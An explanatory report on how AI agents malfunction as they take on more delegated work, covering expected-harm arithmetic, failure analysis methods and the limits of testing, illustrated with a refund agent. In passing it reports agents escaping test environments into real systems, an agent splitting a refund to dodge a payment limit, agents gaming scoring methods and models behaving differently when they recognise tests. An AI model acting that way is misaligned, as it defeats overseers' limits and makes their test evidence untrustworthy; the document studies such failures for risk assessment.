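# Malfunction risk as AI agents receive more responsibility: how autonomous systems fail and how failures are assessed

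## What a malfunction is and why delegation changes the risk

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain their computer systems. People used to do, or at least approve, much of this work, and handing it over to agents is called delegation. Agents get some of it wrong. A system malfunctions when it behaves in a harmful or unwanted way that nobody intended, and malfunction risk is the expected harm from such behaviour.

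The size of that harm depends partly on how good the agent is, but also on how many tasks people give it, what they let it access and how closely they check the results. A manager can change those last three in an afternoon, so the damage from an agent's failures can grow even as the agent improves.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the request with the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. To pay, it calls a tool, in this case a small program that moves the money. Without that tool, it could write emails about refunds but couldn't issue them.

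Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, adopts a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts the tools by what they make possible. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The refund agent could lose money with only one action tool.

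Autonomy is separate from both tools and skill. With the same tools, the refund agent can wait for a clerk to approve each payment or pay straight away. Stein points out that this depends on how someone configured it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates autonomy, how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests. The shop can give the agent more autonomy without changing its capability.

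Putting a number on the risk requires four more terms. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which a failure could occur. The shop would measure it in refund requests, while others use task-hours, tool calls or miles. The *failure rate* is failures divided by exposure, so 40 wrong decisions in 1,000 requests is a rate of 4%. *Severity* is the size of the harm when a failure occurs. For the shop, that might be $30 paid twice or a stranger's home address emailed to the wrong person. The *catch probability* is the chance that a person or system stops or reverses a failure before it does harm. For example, a clerk might reject the payment, or the bank might recover it the next morning.

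The last term is the *operating envelope*, meaning the stated users, inputs, tools and conditions under which a reliability claim should hold. If the shop measured its 4% figure on English messages about orders under $200, the figure may not hold for a Portuguese message about a $3,000 sofa.

### Malfunction, misuse and attack

A customer who gets a refund from a shop's AI agent by lying about a broken lamp has misused the agent. A customer who attaches a document with a hidden instruction to approve everything has attacked it. If the agent loses track of what it has done and pays an honest customer twice, it has malfunctioned. The shop loses money in all three cases, but only the double payment was unintended.

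The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, makes the same distinction. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment. Its chapter on reliability covers hidden instructions of the kind described above, known as prompt injections, in a separate box as failures that someone induces deliberately. Stein groups mistakes with misalignment, where an agent's behaviour departs from what its user wanted, and separates both from misuse.

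Malfunctions and attacks are not entirely separate, though. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) treat an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system. Such a fault usually needs a vulnerability, a weakness already inside the system, which is typically an honest mistake in the software. Repairing honest mistakes therefore also removes some openings for attackers. But a failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to losses from hostile ones, because an attacker who finds a request that fails will send it repeatedly.

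### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and his co-authors wrote down a vocabulary that a committee of computer engineers had begun to assemble in 1980. Its core is a causal chain. A *fault* is the cause of an error. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

Suppose that years ago a programmer at the refund shop stored the prices of some orders in cents and the rest in dollars. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until a customer asks about one of the orders stored in cents. The agent then reads 4900 and concludes that a lamp cost $4,900, when it cost $49. This is an error, but no money has moved yet. If the payment tool refuses anything above $500, the error stops there, as many errors do. If the tool has no limit, it sends the money and the agent has failed.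 That failure can then act as an outside fault for the next system. For example, the accounting software may receive a false record and compute a false tax bill from it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's purpose, not its written specification. Suppose the shop recalls a dangerous toaster but forgets to add the recall to its refund policy. If the agent refuses refunds as the policy requires, it has still failed, because the specification is faulty. Avižienis and colleagues concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and people may recognise them only from the consequences. Agents have many opportunities to fail this way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that older automation ran within fixed actions and predefined workflows, while agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, so users hand over both the task and much of the authority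 to decide how to do it.

If the whole shop is treated as the system, the agent's failure is a fault inside it, and the clerk who stops the payment is one of its protections. Engineers call the effectiveness of such a protection its *coverage*, the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. Catch probability is coverage applied to an agent's failures. The 2004 taxonomy defines trust as accepted dependence, measured by how far one system fails to protect itself against the failures of another. By that definition, a shop that removes the clerk trusts its agent more, even if nobody there decided that the agent deserved it.

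### The harm formula

These quantities combine into one product:

**expected harm = tasks × failure probability × (1 − catch probability) × average severity of an uncaught failure**

Expected harm is the average a shop would approach if it could run the same year many times. The severity used to calculate it must be that of the *uncaught* failures. The average over all failures could mislead, because clerks may be good at spotting a $4,900 lamp and bad at spotting a plausible $90 overpayment, or the reverse.

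Delegation can change every factor. The number of tasks rises because the shop can double the agent's workload without hiring anyone. The probability of failure can rise or fall. A newer model may make fewer mistakes on the same requests, but once the easy refunds go well, the shop is likely to hand over harder ones, such as partial returns and disputed deliveries. Longer tasks also fail more often, which is why researchers measure an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

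The probability of catching a malfunction falls when the clerk no longer approves each payment. It may also fall when the clerk stays but has twenty times as many payments to review, though only experiments can show how much supervisors catch. A bank can return a payment, but some actions, such as sending a letter, cannot be reversed. Severity depends on the agent's permissions, so an agent with a $50 limit cannot lose $3,000 on one request. Stein mentions agents in real use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to tools that let the agents take irreversible actions.

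Suppose a shop has an AI agent handle 1,000 small refunds a year, and a clerk checks nearly all of them. When a better model becomes available, the shop has it handle all 20,000 of its yearly refunds, raises the payment limit and reduces the clerk's work to spot checks.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 20,000 | × 20 |
| Failure probability | 10% | 4% | × 0.4 |
| Catch probability | 95% | 60% | |
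| Share of failures uncaught | 5% | 40% | × 8 |
| Severity of an uncaught failure | $100 | $300 | × 3 |
| **Expected harm** | **$500** | **$96,000** | **× 192** |

Before the change, the agent fails 100 times and 5 of those failures go uncaught. Afterwards, it fails 800 times and 320 go uncaught, each doing three times as much harm. Total harm has grown 192-fold, even though the agent's failure rate has fallen by more than half.

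Volume explains only part of this, because the expected harm per refund also rose from 50 cents to $4.80. To get back to 50 cents by improving the agent alone, the shop would have to cut the agent's failure rate to about 0.4%, a tenth of what it is now. If the shop had kept the clerk's old rate of 95%, the expected harm would be 60 cents per refund, even with the higher payment limit.

The shop may still have been right to delegate. Staff used to handle the other 19,000 refunds, and people sometimes pay the wrong customer too. If staff errors cost more than about $5 per refund, the shop's total losses fell when the agent took over. The formula gives the harm from the agent's failures, but judging whether to delegate also requires knowing the harm from the alternative and the value of the work.

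The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across years. If the 320 uncaught failures were independent, nearly every year would bring between 285 and 355. If they all came from one shared cause, such as a bad policy file that turns up once in a decade, the shop would have nine years with none and one year with about 3,200.

### Why agents' failures are harder to stop

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intended. They list general failures of AI systems, including fabricated information (such as an invented reduced fare for bereaved passengers), basic reasoning errors and breakdowns on unfamiliar inputs. Agents can also fail when using tools, for example by sending a user's private image to an outside service, and groups of agents can fail to coordinate properly. The authors also classify loss of control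 as a malfunction. In this hypothesised scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

They rank agents as the greater risk because a person reads a chatbot's text before anything happens, so every use includes a check, whether or not anyone planned one. An agent's output can be the action itself. A clerk might have noticed the false refund policy in a draft email, but an agent could have paid the refund before anyone saw the error. In the formula, moving from text to action lowers the catch probability before anyone has decided how to supervise the agent. Developers also often cannot anticipate a model's specific failures, which makes it hard to know where to put the remaining checks.

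Bengio and colleagues say the risk is greater when several agents work together. When a lead agent splits a job among subagents, an error can pass from one to the next, as the false record passed from the refund agent to the accounts. Agents built on the same underlying model may also fail together. The researchers say that evidence of this from deployed systems is limited.

They also report that AI systems generally became more reliable after January 2025 and that commercial deployment increased greatly as a result. If this is right, the first two factors of the formula are linked, because a falling failure rate persuades people to hand over more tasks. Better training, access to outside information and trial runs in closed environments all reduce failures, but no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical uses require. Their synthesis covers work published before December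 2025 and describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as few and unstandardised. Their argument that agents are riskier therefore rests more on the mechanism than on measured rates.

### How far delegation has gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of how companies use AI, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single business function. If respondents describe their employers correctly, agents have reached many large companies but only parts of each.

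Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts, so his evidence does not depend on self-description. Action tools rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. It is hard to state an operating envelope for an agent that can open any website. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools, and most of the action tools served medium-stakes tasks such as editing files.

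The best figures on unattended work come from Anthropic, which measured how long its own coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median was about 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many failures they missed.

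Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), which is undesirable if complex tasks fail more often. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and it cannot see reviews that customers carry out elsewhere.

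Managers' accounts of how much they let AI do alone are harder to reconcile. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, more than half said their AI systems can act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval, yet 87% wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI (Help Net Security, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). The survey counted chatbots and older automation as AI systems. Some firms may already be pulling back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of companies that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A different mix of respondents may explain part of such a steep one-month drop.

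## Engineering methods for defining, tracing and correcting failures

Reliability engineers work out how often a system fails, why it fails and whether a repair has helped. They developed their methods in industries such as aerospace and car-making, and some now apply them to AI agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sets out a full programme for doing so. It is a perspective paper that illustrates the programme with examples from driverless cars, an image classifier and a driving simulator, but does not test it on agents.

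### What a reliability claim has to state

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical definition of reliability, which is the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Pan and colleagues infer from this definition that anyone who claims an agent is reliable must define failure, state the operating envelope and supply evidence. If the refund shop says only that its agent is "96% reliable", a reader can't tell whether a rude refusal counts as a failure, or whether the figure covers sofas as well as lamps.

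Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover how the agent worked as well as the result. By this definition, a refund agent that opens a stranger's file while paying the right amount has failed, even if the customer is happy. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. If an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person, they count that as a success.

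Both choices cause problems in practice. A model's written reasoning may be an explanation made up after the fact, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so finding no fault in it doesn't show that the real process was sound. An agent that passed every request to a clerk would have no recorded failures but save nobody any work, so the shop needs to report the share of cases handed over alongside the failure rate.

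### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise.

1. **Component.** The model, its data or a piece of software gives a wrong result. Their example is the Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares.
2. **Operating loop.** An agent repeatedly reads, decides and acts, and this cycle can go wrong even when each step looks plausible. For example, the shop's payment tool confirms late, so the refund agent tries again and pays again.
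3. **Agent conduct.** The agent does something that it had no authority to do. Faced with a $900 refund and a $500 limit, it makes two payments of $450.
4. **Network and governance.** The fault lies in how people have connected or supervised several agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, longer chains led to more violations of authorisation, even when the agents completed more of the work.

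A single incident can involve all four levels. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues place finding a way out at the component level, continuing past the boundary at the loop level, the effects on real systems at the conduct level, and the weak oversight of the tests at the governance level. The first placement is debatable, because an agent that finds a hole in its test environment may be working correctly, in which case the faulty component is the environment.

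The levels are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for causes than for counting incidents. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) instead proposes a stack of eleven layers. Companies will struggle to compare their incident counts until they agree on a scheme.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding possible failures before they happen. A team goes through a system piece by piece and writes down the ways each piece could fail, called *failure modes*, along with their causes and effects. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) standardised the method for the American military. Hospitals use it too. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a hospital team picks a high-risk process,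 brings together people from several disciplines and draws the process as a flowchart before it looks for failures.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by adding failures of memory, conduct and the connections between parts. Their table also gives the signals that would reveal each failure and the controls that would prevent or limit it. An FMEA of the refund agent might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Signal | Control |
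|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong customer | 1–2 | Two customers share a name, or an order number is left over from an earlier chat | Complaints from customers who received nothing | Payment tool compares the names on the request and the order |
| Pays twice | 2 | Payment tool confirms late and the agent retries | Two identical payments for one order | Payment tool refuses the second |
| Applies an old policy | 1–2 | An outdated file is still in the search folder | Replies that cite an expired version | Search tool returns only the current version |
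| Invents a rule | 1 | The policy doesn't cover the case | Replies that cite no clause | Filter holds such replies for a clerk |
| Splits a large refund | 3 | The limit applies to each payment, not each order | Several payments for one order in a day | Limit per order, outside the agent's control |
| Gives the accounts agent an incomplete record | 4 | A summary leaves out the currency | Books and bank statement disagree | Agent sends the original record with the summary |

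Most of the causes and most of the controls are outside the model. A more capable model might retry less often, but a payment tool that rejects identical payments protects the shop whichever model it uses.

One weakness of the table is that it covers each failure separately. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed, so a team checking the parts one by one could miss the danger.

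### The priority score

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so teams traditionally rank failure modes by risk priority number. Engineers rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the failure modes with the highest scores first.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (Bowles, 2005) describes the risk priority number (RPN) as easy to apply but technically flawed. The RPN multiplies ratings that are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest makes the same point with temperature. Multiplication needs a scale with a true zero, which Celsius and Fahrenheit lack, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

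This can put a team's priorities in the wrong order. Suppose the shop compares two failures, and that it happens to know the real quantities behind its ratings:

| | Emails one customer's file to another | Pays twice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 ($50,000) | 4 ($30) |
| Occurrence | 2 (1 in 10,000 requests) | 6 (1 in 100 requests) |
| Detection | 5 (50% missed) | 4 (40% missed) |
| **Priority score** | **90** | **96** |
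| **Expected harm per request** | **$2.50** | **$0.12** |

The priority score ranks the double payment first, but the leaked file has about 20 times the expected harm. Both formulas multiply three numbers, but the harm formula uses dollars and probabilities, which people can meaningfully multiply, while the priority score uses ranks. The ranks reduce a 100-fold difference in frequency to the gap between 2 and 6, and a more than 1,000-fold difference in cost to the gap between 4 and 9.

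According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's newer handbook replaces the product of the three ratings with a table that looks them up together, so that low ratings elsewhere can't cancel out a high severity. Teams with real figures can skip the ratings. They fall back on them for a new agent because it has no such figures.

### Fault trees

FMEA works forward from a part to the consequences of its failure, while a fault tree works backward from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together.

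Suppose the shop wants to know how often it will refund the wrong customer. Its payment tool compares names, and a clerk reviews payments but misses 40% of the bad ones. The shop estimates the probability of each event per request:

```
Wrong customer refunded: 0.0004
└─ AND
   ├─ Agent selects the wrong customer: 0.01
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Lookup tool returns a namesake's order: 0.004
   │     ├─ Agent reuses an order number from an earlier chat: 0.003
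   │     └─ Agent misreads the order number: 0.003
   ├─ Name check misses the error: 0.1
   └─ Clerk misses the error: 0.4
```

For rare causes, the probabilities under an OR gate roughly add up. Here the exact figure is 1 − (0.996 × 0.997 × 0.997), or 0.00997, which rounds to 0.01. If the events under the AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004. With 20,000 refunds a year, the shop would pay the wrong customer about 8 times a year.

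The shop can now compare changes before making them. Removing the clerk would raise the expected number of wrong payments from 8 a year to 20, and removing the name check instead would raise it to 80. A better model that never misread an order number would lower it to about 6, so the cheap name check prevents far more wrong payments than the better model would.

However, a name check can't tell two people called Maria Silva apart. If the shop measured the 10% miss rate on misread order numbers, the rate for namesakes is 100%. That branch alone has a probability of 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016, and the yearly total rises from 8 to about 37. The shop should compare account numbers instead. Drawing the tree prompted someone to ask which errors each check can catch, which may be more useful than the figure at the top.

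### Reporting, correcting and checking

Once an agent is in use, engineers can work from actual failures instead of imagined ones. They handle these failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff report each failure, investigators find its cause, and engineers correct the cause. Then they check whether the failure has become rarer.

Checking whether a fix worked requires a record of how many requests the agent handled and how many times it failed. Suppose a shop finds that its agent made 12 double payments in March, adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it never to pay twice, and finds 3 in April. If the agent handled 10,000 requests in March and 2,500 in April, the rate was 1.2 per 1,000 in both months, so the drop is no evidence that the new line had any effect.

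Pan and colleagues want each failure logged with its severity, the exposure and the exact version of the system. They also want the log to include what the agent retrieved, which tools it used, what changed in its memory, which permissions the system checked and when a person stepped in. They know of no field repository that holds such records for agents, and they consider this a bigger obstacle than the lack of another classification scheme.

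Finding the cause of a failure is harder with agents than with most machines. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Pan and colleagues say that monitoring can support a quick return to an earlier state, but that it remains difficult to work out from the logs which fault occurred and where.

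Someone also has to decide which reports a person should review. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) sorted failures into four severity classes, from catastrophic to negligible, and referred only the top two to people. They tried this on an early-stage auditing system that processed 120 invented bundles of documents, some with planted errors, in 220 runs. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking.

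That would save a lot of reviewing, but the monitors could not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones. The system's parts fitted together badly, and those defects masked the planted errors. Giving human reviewers a short list therefore does not show that the list includes the important failures. Boston and colleagues, four of whom work at the company Reins AI, conclude that a team should repair the connections between parts before trying to detect errors in individual tasks. They tested only one system, using test material they had built themselves.

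### Repairs and reliability growth

When engineers find and correct faults, the failure rate should fall, and they call this fall *reliability growth*. A simple model, which Pan and colleagues fit to records from driverless cars, has this form:

**expected failures in month t = exposure in month t × e^(α + βt)**

α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. If β is negative, the system is becoming more reliable. For example, if e^β is 0.9, the rate falls by 10% a month and halves in about seven months. The formula assumes a smooth trend, but replacing an agent's underlying model could change the rate suddenly. Pan and colleagues suggest including the agent's model version, tools and memory rules in the analysis, so that engineers can compare the rates before and after each change.

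Pan and colleagues count retraining the model, revising its policy and tightening its permissions as repairs to an agent. These repairs differ in how much they affect the agent's other behavior. Making a payment tool refuse identical payments prevents duplicates without changing the rest of the agent. Adding a line to the prompt only makes the failure less likely, and it may change how the agent handles other requests. Retraining changes the model behind every decision, so it might stop the duplicate payments but make the agent worse at handling partial returns.

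A falling rate of double payments is therefore not enough to show that the agent has improved, so the shop also has to retest what worked before. Pan and colleagues apply this rule to systems that modify themselves. They treat every change the system keeps as a repair with its own version number and independent tests, and they want a person to confirm consequential changes. Otherwise, an agent might raise its test score by exploiting the scoring method, and its owners could mistake the higher score for reliability.

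### The reliability case and its expiry date

Pan and colleagues recommend that a company write a reliability case before it gives a system more autonomy. This is a written argument that the system is dependable enough for a stated use, with the evidence attached. Under headings adapted from theirs, the shop's might read:

| Element | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Pay or refuse refund requests under the shop's policy |
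| Operating envelope | Messages in English, orders under $200, current payment and lookup tools |
| Failure definition | Wrong person, wrong amount, breach of policy, or disclosure of another customer's data |
| Metrics | Failures and uncaught failures per 1,000 requests, plus the share of cases passed to a clerk |
| Tests | 2,000 past requests, repeated with slow tools, namesakes and outdated files |
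| Monitoring | Staff audit 200 randomly chosen decisions a week |
| Limits and renewal | No evidence for other languages or larger orders; retest after any change to the model, prompt, policy or tools |

The last row matters more for agents than for most products. Test results describe only the system tested. If the shop switches to a new model, the old failure rate no longer describes its agent. Smaller changes can matter too. If an updated lookup tool starts to write an order date of 4 March as 03/04, the agent may read it as 3 April and pay a refund after the deadline.

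Pan and colleagues ask companies to document each change and retest the parts it affects. With ordinary software, programmers can often trace which functions use the code they changed. With an agent, one model processes every message and makes every decision, so it is hard to rule out an effect on any part of the agent's behavior. Retesting everything after each prompt edit would be safest, but a company that edits its prompt every week may not be able to afford it. A fixed set of tests covering the most severe failures is a possible compromise.

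Evidence can also become outdated even if the shop changes nothing. Rabanser and colleagues note that the conditions an agent can handle change as the surrounding software, data and user behaviour drift. That is one reason to keep auditing decisions after testing ends.

### NIST's guidance

The best-known official guidance in the United States is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Pan and colleagues use it to organise the tasks that accompany their methods, such as assigning responsibility and controlling changes. They add that a reliability claim still needs measured results for the exact system in use.

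NIST is revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerns how agents fail. In April 2026, NIST announced that it was planning a version for critical infrastructure.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) offers a four-stage method for designing tests of AI systems, including agents, around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the framework as an initial public draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The agency is also considering guidance on responding to malfunctions, separate from its guidance on cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

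### The trouble with listing failures in advance

An experienced engineer can list most of the ways a pump can fail, such as leaking, jamming or stopping. But no team can write a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that covers everything an agent with a web browser might do, because the agent can do almost anything a person can do on a website.

Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this objection. The classical definition of reliability requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of demands and specified conditions, and they argue that it doesn't transfer directly to agents. But they still want researchers to work towards defining these things for agents. They point out that software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates long before they had formal models of reliability growth. This precedent is encouraging, although much of that early software did a fixed job,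 while a general-purpose agent may get a new job with every request.

Engineers can reduce the number of ways an agent can fail by restricting what it can do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's and limiting its authority like that of an untrusted software account. A separate program that the agent can't alter checks every action against the permitted tools, targets and amounts. Irreversible actions stay blocked until these controls have worked reliably in use.

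A team can list the possible effects of a failure without listing its causes. A refund agent, for example, may misunderstand a customer in thousands of ways. If it can act only by making payments, almost all of these misunderstandings end with money going to the wrong person, in the wrong amount, more than once or not at all. A limit per order caps the loss on that order even when nobody foresaw the cause.

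Automated checks work less well when an agent's action is a piece of writing, because a program can check whether a payment exceeds $200 but can't easily check whether an email is true. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted, and Pan and colleagues propose a second monitor for such sequences. They concede that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls reduce failures in actual use.

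Narrowing an agent's scope also makes it less useful, which bank supervisors seem willing to accept. The OCC (2026), which oversees national banks in the United States, puts "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" first among the components of its framework for examining banks' use of AI. Judging by Stein's download figures, the wider market has instead been moving towards general-purpose tools, which make an agent's failures hardest to list.

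## What testing and redundancy can prove about rare failures

Suppose the refund agent works through the 2,000 past requests in its reliability case and never emails one customer's file to another customer. An agent that leaked a file once in every 1,000 requests would have about a 14% chance of getting the same result. A test without failures rules out only high failure rates, and ruling out lower rates takes more trials.

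### The rule of three

If an agent fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the shop, 2,000 requests without a leak give an upper bound on the leak rate of 0.15%, or one in 667. An agent that leaks more often than that would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

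To show that the agent leaks a file in at most 1 of 10,000 requests, the shop needs about 30,000 requests without a leak, or eighteen months of refunds. If one leak occurs in n requests, the upper bound on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 47,000 requests. The agent has to be much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. An agent with a true leak rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets through 30,000 requests without a leak only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000.

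The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, someone has to run it for about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The same arithmetic gives the number of miles a driverless car must be driven to prove that it is safe.

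### Why agents strain the assumptions

The rule relies on four assumptions that are hard to meet with agents: p stays the same, the trials are independent, the tests resemble real use, and someone notices every failure.

Each new model has its own failure probability, p. If the shop changes its model every three months, each version handles about 5,000 refunds, so the upper bound on p never falls below 0.06%, even for a version with no failures.

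Repeated runs on the same few tasks measure how consistent an agent is, but they aren't independent trials and can't replace a variety of tasks. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave three language models saved web pages about nine chemical substances and asked for the official hazard statements, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini was right all 90 times. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%. But if a model always gets a given substance right or always gets it wrong, the test has only nine independent trials, and the exact bound is 28%. The researchers' upper estimate of the model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5% when they counted substances instead of runs.

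The tests may also leave out part of the system's *operational profile*, the mix of demands it meets in use. If 1% of the shop's requests are in Portuguese and the test includes none, the agent could fail every one of them. After 30,000 clean trials in English, the bound for all requests is therefore about 1%, not 0.01%.

A model may recognise a test from clues such as invented customer names. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the clean trials show only how it behaves in tests, however many are run. If graders notice only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 5/n.

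### How reliable critical systems have to be

For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B) ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its consequences. Catastrophic failure conditions should have an average probability of about 1 in 1 billion or less per flight hour. The limit is 1 in 10 million for hazardous conditions and 1 in 100,000 for major ones. Each limit applies to a single kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

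IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and measures them on two scales. A system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, has a target for dangerous failures per demand, meaning each time it is needed. A system that acts more often, or all the time, has a target for dangerous failures per hour. Summaries often confuse the two. The table gives the range for each level and the failure-free record that the rule of three requires for the upper end of that range.

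| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
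| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Running an agent on 30,000 tasks without a failure doesn't justify claiming SIL 4 if the agent acts all day. Such an agent belongs on the hourly scale, where SIL 4 requires 300 million hours without a failure. The levels apply only to functions that protect people from harm, so a refund agent doesn't need one, but an agent that controls a chemical reactor might.

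### The limits of certification by testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for flight software. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

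Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one by one. Between the first repair and the sixth, the program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

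Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests have to cover an enormous number of inputs. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 months. Many agents are closer to this case. The refund agent gets a request about every 26 minutes, and the shop can test thousands of copies at once. However, someone also has to check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the test. Checking answers is probably the main obstacle for agents that write emails.

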